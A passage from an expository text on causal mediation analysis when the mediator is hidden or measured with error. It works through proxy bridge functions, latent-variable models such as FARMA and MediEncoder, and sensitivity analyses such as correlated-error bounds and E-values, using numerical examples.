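| Pass rate on the test W | 0.75 | 0.45 |

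The bridge equation becomes two equations in two unknowns:

0.75 h(1) + 0.25 h(0) = 0.65

0.45 h(1) + 0.55 h(0) = 0.35

The solution is h(1) = 0.9 and h(0) = −0.1. Half of the non-attenders pass the test, so the average of h among them is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.40. The indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 and the direct effect is 0.10, and both are correct. Treating the test as the mediator gave an indirect effect of 0.035.

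Attenders who pass the test succeed at a rate of 0.63, and those who fail succeed at a rate of 0.40. To make up for the test's errors, h spreads these values apart to 0.9 and −0.1, which are not success rates, so one can be negative. Among people with the capacity, 80% of whom pass, h averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.70. Among people without it, 30% of whom pass, h averages 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × (−0.1) = 0.20. These averages are the attenders' true success rates with and without the capacity.

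The match follows from the assumptions. Both sides of the bridge equation are averages over the hidden capacity. The left side averages the success rate at each level of capacity, because Z does not predict success once capacity is known. The right side averages the mean of h(W) at each level, with the same weights, because the test result depends only on capacity. The difference between the success rate and the mean of h(W), as a function of capacity, therefore averages to zero at every value of Z, and by completeness it is zero at every level of capacity. Attendance does not affect the test directly, so h(W) has the same mean among attenders and non-attenders with the same capacity. Averaging h(W) over non-attenders therefore combines the treated success rates with the untreated distribution of capacity, as the mediation formula does.

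When every relationship is linear and there are no covariates, h is a straight line and the result simplifies to:

indirect effect = [Cov(Y, Z | A = 1) / Cov(W, Z | A = 1)] × (E[W | A = 1] − E[W | A = 0])

The ratio is an instrumental-variable estimate that uses Z as the instrument for the noisy W. If W rises by λ for each unit of the mediator, the ratio is γ/λ and the difference in means is λβ. Their product is therefore βγ, whatever the test's scale or reliability. Like a correction for known reliability, this method removes bias from noise but not from confounding.

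The ratio is also unreliable when Z is a weak proxy. If 72% of attenders with good ratings and 68% of those with poor ratings had the capacity, the two groups' success rates would differ by only 0.02, and so would their pass rates. With 500 attenders at each rating, chance typically moves such a difference by about 0.03, so the estimated ratio could take almost any value.

### The treatment bridge and multiple robustness

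Ghassami and colleagues give a second route to the same average, which reweights the treated group until its mediator has the untreated distribution. The weights come from a treatment bridge function q that solves:

E[q(Z, C) | W, A = 1, C] = P(W | A = 0, C) / P(W | A = 1, C)

In a trial that assigns everyone to treatment with the same probability, the average of q(Z, C) × Y over the treated group then equals E[Y(1, M(0))]. This approach requires W, not Z, to be complete for the mediator.

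In the example, two thirds of attenders have good ratings. The solution gives each attender with a good rating a weight of q(1) = 0.25 and each with a poor rating a weight of q(0) = 2.5. This weighting lowers the share of attenders with the capacity from 70% to 40%, the share among non-attenders. The weighted success rate is (2/3) × 0.25 × 0.65 + (1/3) × 2.5 × 0.35 = 0.40.

The estimator that Ghassami and colleagues recommend uses both bridges. In a randomised trial without covariates, it is:

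E[h(W) | A = 0] + E[q(Z) × {Y − h(W)} | A = 1]

The second term is zero if h is right, and it corrects the error if h is wrong but q is right. Suppose an analyst wrongly used the success rates of people who pass and fail, 0.63 and 0.40, as h. The first term would be 0.515, the second would be −0.115, and the sum would still be 0.40.

Statisticians call this property multiple robustness. When covariates matter, the analyst also needs a correct model for the probability of treatment or, alongside the right h, for the distribution of W in the untreated group. In a trial, the researchers set the treatment probabilities, so they need only one of the two bridges to be right. Multiple robustness protects against poor models of h and q, but not against invalid proxies. Whenever both bridge equations have solutions, the two routes give the same number even if the proxies violate the independence conditions,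 so their agreement is not evidence that the number is correct.

In simulations with valid proxies, the combined estimator did better than either bridge alone, but it needed a lot of data. With a one-dimensional mediator, about 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value, and their average width fell from 0.29 with 4,000 people to 0.19 with 8,000. With a two-dimensional mediator and five covariates, the average width was 2.4 with 4,000 people and 1.4 with 8,000. The job-search trial had 1,801 participants, less than half the smaller of these sample sizes.

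### Recovering the mediator itself

The bridges give the indirect effect, but not how many people have the capacity or how much it helps them. Guo and colleagues compare them with array decomposition, a method that recovers the whole joint distribution of the hidden and observed variables. One version for hidden mediators requires W, Z and Y to be mutually independent given the mediator and the treatment, so W may no longer affect the outcome. Applied to the course, it would show that 70% of attenders belong to a group with a success rate of 0.7 and 30% to a group with a success rate of 0.2.

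It would not show which group has the capacity. Guo, Ghassami and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Estimation under Proxy-Based Full-Law Identification*, add an assumption to determine which group is which, for example that a known summary of one proxy's distribution equals the hidden value. The indirect effect does not depend on how the groups are labeled, because the mediation formula sums over all levels of the mediator. Neither method can confirm that the hidden variable is the capacity a researcher has in mind, because that depends on what the proxies measure. Factor models have the same limitation.

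### When people choose their own treatment

So far a coin toss has decided who attends. Suppose instead that people choose, that half of them attend, and that motivated people are more likely both to attend and to succeed. The difference in success rates between attenders and non-attenders then no longer equals the effect of the course.

Pearl's front-door criterion can still recover that effect from an observed mediator. It requires full mediation, and it requires that nothing hidden confounds the mediator with either the treatment or the outcome. Ghassami and colleagues extend the criterion to a hidden mediator, using the same conditions on the proxies and the same bridges. Without covariates, the average outcome if nobody were treated is:

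E[Y(0)] = P(A = 0) × E[Y | A = 0] + P(A = 1) × E[h(W) | A = 0]

The first term is the observed success rate of non-attenders. The second estimates the success rate attenders would have had if they had not attended. Because the course affects success only through capacity, this estimate only requires giving attenders the untreated distribution of capacity. The bridge function then gives a success rate of 0.40.

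Attenders succeed at a rate of 0.55, so the course raises their success rate by 0.15. The raw difference between the groups, 0.25, overstates the effect by 0.10 because attenders are more motivated. In the randomised trial, the same figures reflected a total effect of 0.25, of which 0.10 was direct. Both accounts fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to know how people came to attend and whether the course has a direct effect.

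The front-door assumptions are hard to believe in this case. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) notes the common criticism that whatever confounds treatment and outcome often affects the mediator too. Motivated people, for example, probably learn more from a course and are also more likely to attend it. The paper's method allows for such a confounder if researchers have proxies of it, but it requires an observed mediator.

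Full mediation is equally doubtful, but the formula can still be interpreted without it. Average success in the population is 0.425, and the formula gives 0.35. Under a cross-world assumption, the difference of 0.075 is how much average success would fall if everyone kept their current treatment but had their untreated level of capacity. This "population intervention indirect effect" is identifiable even when the treatment and outcome are confounded and the treatment also has a direct effect.

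### A hidden confounder needs different proxies

Bridge functions were first used to deal with hidden confounders, in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016). *Proximal mediation analysis* (Dukes, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2023) applied them to direct and indirect effects. Despite the similar name, its method solves a different problem from the one above, because it assumes that researchers observe the mediator and that the hidden variable is a common cause of treatment, mediator and outcome.

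Dukes and colleagues use the example of Job Corps, a training programme whose investigators asked whether it reduced crime by increasing employment. Employment is easy to record, but motivation, which may affect enrolment, employment and crime, is not. They therefore need two proxies of motivation, W and Z. The programme and employment must not affect W, and Z must not affect employment or crime. They use two nested bridge functions. The first stands in for the outcome among treated people, and the second stands in for the first among untreated people.

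A questionnaire about motivation, filled in before the course, might meet these conditions. It could not serve as W for a hidden capacity that the course is meant to raise, because people answer it before the course has changed anything. A test taken after the course is a natural proxy for that capacity but a poor one for earlier motivation, because the course may have changed the score. A study of a claimed capacity will often have both a hidden mediator and a hidden common cause of that mediator and the outcome, and neither theorem covers that case.

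### Conditions that real proxies may fail

The most obvious pair of proxies is two tests of the same capacity, but such tests often share a format. As with Cronbach's alpha, the method counts whatever the tests share as part of the mediator. In the linear example, β = 0.5, γ = 0.8 and the true indirect effect is 0.40. Suppose the capacity has a variance of 1.5 within each arm, and skill at multiple-choice questions, with a variance of 0.5, adds equally to both test scores. W and Z are then related even among people with the same capacity. The ratio of covariances falls from 0.8 to (0.8 × 1.5) / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.6, and the estimated indirect effect falls to 0.30.

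The bias is upward instead if Z shares its format with the outcome and W does not. If each unit of multiple-choice skill adds 0.6 to the outcome, the ratio rises to 1.0 and the estimated indirect effect to 0.50. An instructor's rating avoids the shared format, but the instructor may give higher ratings for enthusiasm, and enthusiasm could also help people succeed.

A course that teaches the test distorts the estimate more if the analyst uses that test as W. If drilling raises the pass rate of attenders without the capacity from 30% to 60%, as before, the bridge becomes h(1) = 1.2 and h(0) = −1.3. Its average among non-attenders is then −0.05, and a success rate can't be negative, so the analyst would know that something was wrong. But if drilling raised the pass rate only to 35%, the estimated indirect effect would be 0.18 instead of 0.15, with no visible sign of a problem.

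The analyst can avoid this by using the drilled test as Z and an unfamiliar test as W. Both bridges use Z only within the treated group, so it does not matter if the course inflates scores on Z, unless what people learn from the drilling also helps them with the outcome or the other test.

We can partly check whether a bridge exists when Z has more categories than W. If the instructor's rating had three levels, the two values of h would have to satisfy three equations. For a bridge to exist, the success rates plotted against the pass rates at each rating would have to fall on a straight line, apart from sampling error. Points well off the line would rule it out. A drilled W could still pass this check, because the check uses only attenders and the bias comes from comparing them with non-attenders.

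For hidden confounders, statisticians have begun to develop methods that tolerate some invalid proxies. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) shows how to select the valid ones in a linear model. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) does not require this selection but assumes that the proxies on the outcome side are valid.

Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, had to justify their choice of proxies when they studied whether a college-preparatory track in American high schools raises adult wages by improving test scores. The hidden variable is a set of traits such as self-discipline, which the track may change and which may affect both scores and wages. For Z they used lateness, absence and time spent on homework, and for W they used suspensions, fights and arrests. The conditions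 on these proxies resemble those for a hidden mediator, so they allow the track to affect homework directly and an arrest to lower wages directly.

In Wu and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 people and valid proxies, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92–93% of the time, but only 21–34% of the time when they treated the proxies as the hidden variable itself. In the school data, they estimated that the path through test scores raises wages by $3.18 an hour when the traits and all other influences are at their college-track level, and lowers wages by $3.47 an hour when they are at their general-track level. They suggest that academic gains may not raise wages without matching gains in the other traits.

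The estimates also require that the college track does not directly reduce suspensions, fights or arrests, that missing school does not directly lower wages, and that none of the proxies directly affects test scores. Some of these assumptions are doubtful, because students who miss lessons probably learn less, whatever their self-discipline, and a school may be slower to suspend students on the college track than other students for the same behaviour.

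## What do latent-variable models add, and what do they assume?

The proxy method uses two measurements of the hidden mediator. Researchers who study abilities or attitudes often have more, such as results from several tests or answers to a dozen survey questions. Latent-variable models use all of them at once, but the researcher has to specify how each measurement depends on the mediator, and usually has to assume that some direct effects allowed by the proxy method don't exist.

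### The factor model

The simplest latent-variable model describes each of the indicators X1 to Xk as a multiple of the hidden mediator plus an error:

Xj = τj + λjM + εj

The loading λj is the amount by which Xj rises when M rises by one unit. The intercept τj is the average score when M is zero, and εj covers everything else that affects the score. In the standard version, the errors are unrelated to one another, the mediator, the treatment and the outcome, and the loadings and intercepts are the same in both arms. The model therefore assumes that the course affects test scores only through M and that no test result directly affects the outcome.

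Under these assumptions, two scores vary together within an arm only because both depend on M, so their covariance is λiλjVar(M | A). Suppose the covariance is 1.2 for the first and second tests, 1.8 for the first and third, and 1.44 for the second and third. These figures determine the relative sizes of the loadings but not the units of M, because doubling every value of M and halving every loading would leave the scores unchanged. The analyst has to choose the units, often by setting one test's loading to 1 and its intercept to 0. With λ1 = 1:

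- λ2 = 1.44 / 1.8 = 0.8
- λ3 = 1.44 / 1.2 = 1.2
- Var(M | A) = 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5

If the first test has a total variance of 2.5 within an arm, its reliability is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. An analyst with only one test would need to get the reliability from another source.

Combining this measurement model with the two regressions of the product method gives a structural equation model. If the course raises the average score on the first test by 0.5, then β = 0.5. If that test's covariance with the outcome is 1.2 within an arm, then γ = 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, and the indirect effect is 0.40. Some analysts choose units in which M has a variance of 1 within each arm, which changes β to 0.41 and γ to 0.98 but leaves their product at 0.40.

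Two tests would have been enough here, because the outcome can serve as the third indicator, as it does in the linear proxy formula. Further tests make the estimate more precise. They also allow a check on the model, because a single set of loadings has to account for every covariance.

### When the outcome is not linear

In *Causal mediation analysis with a latent mediator*, Albert, Geng and Nelson (2015) dealt with outcomes that follow a nonlinear model, for which multiplying coefficients does not give the indirect effect. They assumed that the hidden mediator is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and fitted the equations for the measurements, the mediator and the outcome together.

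The likelihood of the data averages over every value the mediator could have, and this average usually has no simple formula. Albert and colleagues therefore used an approximate Monte Carlo EM algorithm. This algorithm uses its current estimates to simulate plausible mediator values for each person, given that person's observed data. It then re-estimates the equations using the simulated values, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. The mediation formula converts the fitted equations into natural direct and indirect effects.

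They applied the method to the effect of mothers' education on tooth decay in adolescents, with oral health behaviour as the hidden mediator. In simulations of scenarios they considered plausible, the estimators performed well. But the method still requires sequential ignorability, which they describe as untestable, so they added a sensitivity analysis. In the dental study, a family's income could affect both how its children look after their teeth and how much decay they have.

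### Questionnaires with ordered answers

Many questionnaires ask people how strongly they agree with a statement on a scale from 1 to 5. The linear factor model treats these answers as measurements on a continuous scale, although the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. Varacca (2024), in *Latently Mediating*, uses item response theory, a family of models that psychologists developed for test questions. For question q, the log odds of giving answer r instead of the answer just below it are:

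aqM − bq − tr

The discrimination aq acts as a loading. A one-unit rise in M multiplies these odds by about 7.4 if aq is 2, and by about 1.6 if aq is 0.5. A higher difficulty bq makes high answers to question q less likely. The thresholds tr describe the spacing of the answers, which this model assumes is the same for every question.

As in the factor model, several sets of values predict the same answers, so Varacca adds constraints. The difficulties and the thresholds each sum to zero, so a constant cannot be shifted between them and M. Every discrimination is positive, which fixes the high end of the scale. The variance of M around its predicted value is 1, which sets the units. Varacca uses a second model of the same form for the outcome, because attitudes such as the intention to buy something also cannot be measured directly.

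The estimation is Bayesian. A sampling algorithm draws many sets of plausible values for all the coefficients and hidden traits together. For each set, a second algorithm simulates every respondent's mediator with and without the treatment. It then simulates their outcome under each combination of treatment and mediator, including treatment paired with the mediator value simulated without it, and averages over respondents. Like Albert and colleagues, Varacca assumes sequential ignorability.

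In simulations with 50, 100 and 150 respondents and three to eight questions per trait, the method recovered the true effects well on average. Varacca generated the data from the same model that the method fitted, so the simulations show that the computation works but not how the method performs when the model is wrong.

Varacca applied the method to an online experiment on food labels, with 1,524 respondents in Italy and the Netherlands across four conditions. The analysis compared people who saw a Nutri-Score nutrition label with people who saw no label. Seven questions measured how healthy the product seemed, and three measured the intention to buy it. The label had a positive direct effect on the intention to buy and a negative indirect effect through perceived healthiness.

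The 95% interval for the indirect effect excluded zero when Varacca multiplied coefficients, but included zero when the algorithm simulated individual respondents. Varacca prefers the wider interval as more cautious, but the narrower one seems more appropriate for the average effect in a population. The extra width comes from chance differences among the simulated respondents and would disappear with enough of them. Hidden confounding is a greater concern, because the estimated indirect effect moved towards zero when Varacca allowed for unmeasured causes that push both traits in the same direction.

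### Allowing for hidden confounders

*RAPSEM* (Morelli, Faleh and Brandt, 2025) keeps the factor model but replaces sequential ignorability with the assumption that the treatment and the mediator each have the same effect on the outcome for everyone (the "no-effect-modifier" assumption). Under this assumption, its rank-preserving structural equation model allows unmeasured variables to affect both the mediator and the outcome, provided that the treatment is randomly assigned.

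The method also requires the treatment to change the mediator more in some people than in others, in a way that a measured covariate predicts. Suppose half the people on the course are beginners, whose capacity it raises by 0.7, and half are advanced learners, whose capacity it raises by 0.3. The trial shows that the course improves the outcome by 0.56 for beginners and by 0.24 for advanced learners. If θ is the direct effect and γ the effect of capacity, both the same in the two groups, then:

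θ + 0.7γ = 0.56

θ + 0.3γ = 0.24

The solution is γ = 0.8 and θ = 0. These equations compare randomised groups, not high and low scorers within the same arm, so confounding of capacity and outcome does not bias the solution. If the course raised capacity equally in both groups, the two equations would be the same and have no unique solution.

Morelli and colleagues estimate controlled effects, but the natural indirect effect follows easily from the assumption that capacity has the same effect, γ, on everyone. The natural indirect effect is then γ times the average gain in capacity, or 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, with no separate cross-world assumption needed. Assuming a constant effect also rules out populations in which the people whose capacity responds to treatment benefit least from added capacity.

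In practice the covariates are also hidden and can take many values, so estimation has two stages. The first fits a factor model and uses it to calculate scores for the mediator, the outcome and the covariates. The second predicts how much the treatment changes each person's mediator and solves a larger version of the equations above, correcting for the error that remains in the scores.

Morelli and colleagues simulated trials of 100 to 1,000 people in which the mediator had no effect. With moderate or strong confounding, ordinary structural equation models gave false positives in nearly every large trial, while the new method's false positive rate never exceeded 10%. However, the new method had low statistical power. When the mediator explained 10% of the variance in the outcome, the method had an 80% chance of detecting its effect only with at least 500 people, reasonably reliable measurements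 and a treatment effect on the mediator that varied enough between people. When the mediator explained 5%, even 1,000 people were usually too few.

They also describe the method as robust to violations of the no-effect-modifier assumption, but their simulations tested only a mild violation. The hidden confounder changed the direct effect of treatment but was unrelated to the covariates, so the average direct effect was the same at every level of the covariates. A direct effect that varies with the covariates is more damaging. Suppose the course also encourages beginners, which improves their outcome by a further 0.10. The right side of the first equation becomes 0.66, and the solution becomes γ = 1.05 and θ = −0.075. The estimated indirect effect is then 0.525 instead of 0.40, and the course appears to have a slightly harmful direct effect.

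Morelli and colleagues argue that the assumption is often plausible because standardised treatments, such as a fixed programme of cognitive behavioural therapy, are designed to benefit everyone similarly. But their method works only if the treatment's effect on the mediator differs between people. It is hard to see why a therapy would change some patients' beliefs much more than others' while helping them all equally in every other way.

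### Thousands of imperfect measurements

The calculation with three tests assumed that their errors were uncorrelated. If the errors can be correlated in unknown ways, part of the covariance of 1.2 between the first two tests could come from shared error, and three tests no longer determine the loadings. Yadav and colleagues allow for such correlations, which is why their model generally identifies the effects only as the number of measurements, or surrogates, grows.

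Many surrogates can make up for this, because errors specific to one surrogate, or shared by only a few, average out. Suppose each test has a loading of 1 and an error variance of 1, and the true indirect effect is 0.40. An analyst who uses the average score as the mediator would get the estimates in the middle column below.

| Number of tests averaged | Estimated indirect effect if errors are separate | Estimated indirect effect if tests share a format |
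|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 0.397 | 0.299 |

In the middle column, the bias falls from 0.160 to 0.025 to 0.003, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests. Yadav and colleagues prove a similar result for their linear model. When both the covariates and the mediator are hidden, the error is at most a constant times (1/p + 1/q), where p is the number of covariate surrogates and q is the number of mediator surrogates. With any finite number of surrogates, some bias may remain, and its size cannot be determined from the data.

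The result holds only if each hidden factor influences a substantial share of the surrogates and no error is shared by most of them. The right-hand column shows what happens when scores on every test also depend on multiple-choice skill, as in the proxy example. The estimates then approach the same 0.30, however many tests there are.

Yadav and colleagues call their method FARMA, short for factor-adjusted regression for mediation analysis. Its estimation steps are:

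1. Split the sample in half. In one half, find the weighted sums of the surrogates that vary most from person to person, known as principal components.
2. Use these weights to calculate covariate and mediator scores for everyone in the other half.
3. Among the treated people in that half, regress the outcome on the scores.
4. Among the untreated, use the mediator coefficients from step 3 to estimate what the mediator would contribute to the outcome at its untreated level.
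5. Combine the two regressions to estimate E[Y(1, M(0))], then swap the halves and average the results.

The simulated studies had 500 to 2,500 people and 500 to 5,000 surrogates of each kind. In the main design, between 93% and 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The analyst does not need to know the number of factors, because extracting seven components when there were three factors did no harm. Extracting too few could cause bias that persisted in larger samples.

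### Depression, methylation and cognition

Yadav and colleagues applied FARMA to 649 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, an observational study. The treatment was a score above 5 on a 15-point depression scale, and the outcome was cognitive impairment on a scale from 0 to 85. The mediator surrogates were DNA methylation readings at 3,206 sites that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's disease.

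People with depressive symptoms scored an estimated 3.62 points worse on the cognitive scale (95% interval 1.68 to 6.19). The estimated indirect effect through the hidden methylation factors was 0.04 points (interval −0.51 to 0.49). Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that this is little evidence for mediation but does not rule it out.

The results call for caution for three reasons. The measurements came from the earliest visit with suitable data, so the analysis cannot show whether low mood came before poor cognition or resulted from it. The 171 covariate surrogates were mostly powers and products of ten original variables, so they are not 171 separate measurements. The theory behind the confidence intervals also requires the number of surrogates of each kind to grow faster than the sample size, but this study had fewer covariate surrogates than people.

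Methylation may also depend nonlinearly on the hidden process, which a linear factor model would not capture. *MediEncoder* (Bo, Mukherjee and Ghassami, 2026) replaces the principal components with neural networks. One network compresses the covariates into a few scores, and another does the same for the mediator surrogates. Training favors scores that retain enough information to reconstruct the original data, and mediator scores that the treatment and covariate scores can predict. The scores then go into an estimator that tolerates some errors in its component models.

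In simulations with nonlinear measurements and 3,000 people, the typical error was 0.29 for MediEncoder and 0.37 for linear projection. On the same Alzheimer's data, Bo and colleagues estimated an indirect effect of 0.35 points, with an interval from −2.15 to 3.77. They estimated a total effect of 3.57 points, so the data are compatible with methylation mediating all of it or none of it. The extra flexibility made the estimate much less precise than FARMA's, and 649 people may be too few for such a flexible model.

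### What the name of a factor rests on

All these methods estimate the effect that passes through whatever the measurements have in common, and the researcher decides what to call it. The same data and estimates can fit more than one name. Varacca introduces the mediator in the food-label experiment as how healthy respondents think the product is, but the article's conclusion calls it the respondents' health consciousness. A label could easily change how healthy a product seems, whereas health consciousness is a trait that people would mostly have before the experiment.

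Similarly, Yadav and colleagues interpret the methylation factors as oxidative stress because earlier evidence indicates that oxidative stress alters methylation. But age and the mix of cell types in a sample also affect methylation, and the leading components might reflect those instead. If so, we would learn little about oxidative stress from the near-zero indirect effect.

A common factor may not represent a single capacity. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 25 of their 50 skills and have a correlation of about 0.5, so a one-factor model fits the scores well. A course that trained ten of the skills would raise most of the scores and appear to improve a general capacity that doesn't exist.

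A good fit also does not show that a factor affects the outcome. In the example with three tests, the first test had a covariance of 1.2 with the outcome. Two models reproduce this covariance and fit the data equally well. In the first, capacity has an effect of 0.8 on the outcome with no confounding, and the indirect effect is 0.40. In the second, an unmeasured common cause produces the whole covariance, capacity has no effect on the outcome, and the indirect effect is zero.

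Latent-variable researchers reply that the name should come from evidence gathered outside the mediation analysis. Varacca assumes that researchers have validated the meaning of their scale before or during the experiment, for instance in a pilot study. Item response models can help show which questions track the trait closely and which add little. Varacca also suggests tying the scale to something observable, for example by checking whether people with a stronger intention to buy a product will pay more for it. Morelli and colleagues add that theory only proposes a mediator, which researchers should reject if the data do not support it.

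Bo and colleagues offer the more technical defence that an analyst can estimate the size of an indirect effect without recovering the true factors, because any scores that preserve the same information give the same answer. This is correct, and it may be enough for a planner who wants to know how much of an effect passes through whatever the methylation readings reflect. It does not help someone who wants to know whether the readings reflect oxidative stress, and they acknowledge that the learned mediators may be hard to interpret biologically.

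Outside validation is the better defence, but its value depends on the treatment. A pilot study shows what a test measures in people who have not taken the course, but a course that teaches the test can change what it measures. The statistics for individual questions do not solve this problem because, like Cronbach's alpha, they treat whatever the questions share as the trait. The trial can provide some evidence, because a course that worked only through the factor would raise scores on the three tests by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, in proportion to their loadings.

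## How wrong must the assumptions be to overturn a result?

Each method so far gives an indirect effect only if the analyst assumes something that the data cannot confirm, such as a test's reliability or the absence of hidden common causes. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a failure of that assumption would matter. The analyst supposes a violation of a given size, recalculates the effect, and repeats this with larger violations until the conclusion changes. The tipping point is the size of violation at which this happens. Readers can then judge whether a violation that large is plausible.

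### Correlated errors

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto's method deals with hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome. Each of the two regressions in the product method has an error term, and sequential ignorability implies that these errors are uncorrelated. A hidden trait that raises both capacity and success would make them positively correlated. If the treatment is random and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the indirect effect is:

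β × (σY / σM) × [φ − ρ√((1 − φ²) / (1 − ρ²))]

Here σM and σY are the standard deviations of the mediator and outcome within a treatment arm, and φ is the correlation between the two variables. The data determine everything in the formula except ρ, which could be anything between −1 and 1.

In the earlier linear example, the apparent indirect effect was 0.24 out of a total effect of 0.40. Suppose that within each arm the outcome's standard deviation is 1.2 times the score's, and the correlation between them is 0.4. With ρ = 0, the formula gives 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. With ρ = 0.2 it gives 0.13, and with ρ = 0.4 it gives zero. The effect always changes sign where ρ equals φ, the observed correlation, so calculating this tipping point adds little unless the researcher has some idea of which values of ρ are plausible.

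Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment on news coverage of the Ku Klux Klan. Each participant saw a story that framed a Klan event either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public-order story appeared to reduce tolerance of the Klan by making people care more about public order. The estimated indirect effect was −0.51, with an interval from −0.97 to −0.05.

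This estimate would stay negative unless ρ fell below −0.68. The square of ρ equals the share of the mediator's remaining variance that the hidden cause explains, multiplied by the same share for the outcome. A single hidden cause would therefore have to explain about 68% of the remaining variance in each, and raise one while lowering the other. After allowing for sampling error, a weaker hidden cause would be enough to put the result in doubt, because the interval includes zero once ρ reaches −0.49. The most obvious hidden cause was conservatism, which probably raises both concern for public order and tolerance of the Klan. That would make ρ positive and the true indirect effect more strongly negative.

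Other results are much more fragile. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* examines whether migration explains how bushfires affect the supply of doctors in Australia. The estimated indirect effects reached zero at a ρ of about 0.10, and their intervals included zero even assuming no confounding.

The method assumes that the hidden cause precedes treatment, so it does not cover a trait that the course itself changes. Noise in the mediator also affects ρ, though analysts usually interpret ρ as confounding alone. People who score well by luck do worse later than their scores predict, so luck raises the error in the mediator equation and lowers the error in the outcome equation. In the linear example, where reliability is 0.6 and there is no confounding, ρ is −0.28. With this value, the formula gives the true indirect effect of 0.40. An analyst who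 considered only traits that raise both the score and the later outcome would try positive values of ρ and move away from the true effect.

### Mediational E-values

For yes-or-no outcomes, many researchers report an E-value, which describes on the risk-ratio scale how strong confounding would have to be to explain an effect away. Mediational E-values rest on a bound that Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele derived in 2016. It uses two quantities:

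- RR_UY is the largest ratio by which the hidden confounder changes the risk of the outcome among treated people with the same mediator value.
- RR_AU is the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among treated than untreated people with the same mediator value.

Confounding can then make the estimate of E[Y(1, M(0))] too high by at most a factor of RR_UY × RR_AU / (RR_UY + RR_AU − 1). If the two quantities are equal, an effect with a risk ratio of RR disappears only if they reach:

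E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the course example, the missing average is 0.40 and the success rate without the course is 0.30, so the direct effect has a risk ratio of 1.33 and an E-value of 2.0. The indirect effect's risk ratio is 0.55 / 0.40, or 1.38, which gives an E-value of 2.1.

These figures use the true capacity. If researchers use the imperfect test instead, the E-value falls to 1.3 for the indirect effect and rises to 2.8 for the direct effect. The direct effect now seems harder to attribute to confounding, although more than half of it comes from the test's errors. An E-value describes robustness to confounding and does not account for measurement error.

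*The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older workers in Germany, reports E-values of 1.92 for women and 3.06 for men for the indirect effect of education on physical health. *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours*, which analyses a trial of a digital health programme for Australian adolescents, reports E-values between 1.29 and 1.43 for the indirect effects on sleep, alcohol and tobacco, so fairly weak confounding could account for these effects. Both articles describe the E-value as the strength of a confounder's association with the mediators and the outcome. But RR_AU compares treated and untreated people with the same mediator value, and few researchers will have a good sense of how large that ratio could be.

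A low E-value can also make a result look more fragile than it is. Sjölander and Waernbaum (2024), in *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding*, construct an example in which the direct effect has a seemingly modest E-value of 2.13. But the observed frequencies alone imply that E[Y(1, M(0))] is at least 0.59, while the success rate without treatment is 0.54, so no mediator–outcome confounding, however strong, could explain away the direct effect. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Their improved lower bound was more than 20% closer to the truth than the older one in only 4% of a million randomly generated populations, even when the analyst knew the true strength of confounding.

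Critics of E-values also object that the formula depends only on the estimated risk ratio, not on what researchers know about likely confounders. A high E-value is less reassuring when dozens of weak confounders could together cause a large bias.

*Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (Ohnishi and Li, 2026) keeps the two parts of confounding separate instead of reducing them to one number. Let v be the variance in the outcome that the hidden trait explains, and let L be the largest factor by which any type of person is more common among people with a given mediator value. Confounding then shifts the average outcome at that mediator value by at most √(v(L − 1)). For the course, suppose that a hidden trait explains 10% of the variance in success at each level of capacity, and that L is 1.25. The paper's formula makes one correction for each arm, and together these could move the missing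 average by up to 0.13. The indirect effect would lie between 0.02 and 0.28, and the direct effect between −0.03 and 0.23. Confounding of this strength could therefore account for all of the direct effect but not all of the indirect effect.

### How unreliable would the test have to be?

In a linear model, random noise in the measured mediator multiplies the estimated indirect effect by r, the test's reliability within each arm, so dividing the estimate by r corrects it. The corrected indirect effect equals the total effect, which means full mediation, when r equals the estimated indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the linear example, this is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. To claim that the treatment also works by another route, a researcher therefore has to argue that r is above 0.6.

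The data only loosely constrain r. Without noise, the correlation between mediator and outcome within an arm would be 0.4 / √r. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so r must be at least 0.16, and the indirect effect could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.50.

No value of r brings the estimate to zero, so someone who doubts that the capacity matters at all has to argue that the estimate is confounded or that the course teaches students the test itself.

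### Varying reliability and confounding together

Suppose, as before, that confounding adds k to the slope of the outcome on a perfectly measured mediator. In the linear example, the observed slope on the score is 0.48, so the true slope is 0.48 / r − k, and the indirect effect is half of that. The table shows the indirect effect for several combinations of r and k. The total effect is 0.40 in every case.

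| Reliability | k = −0.2 | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

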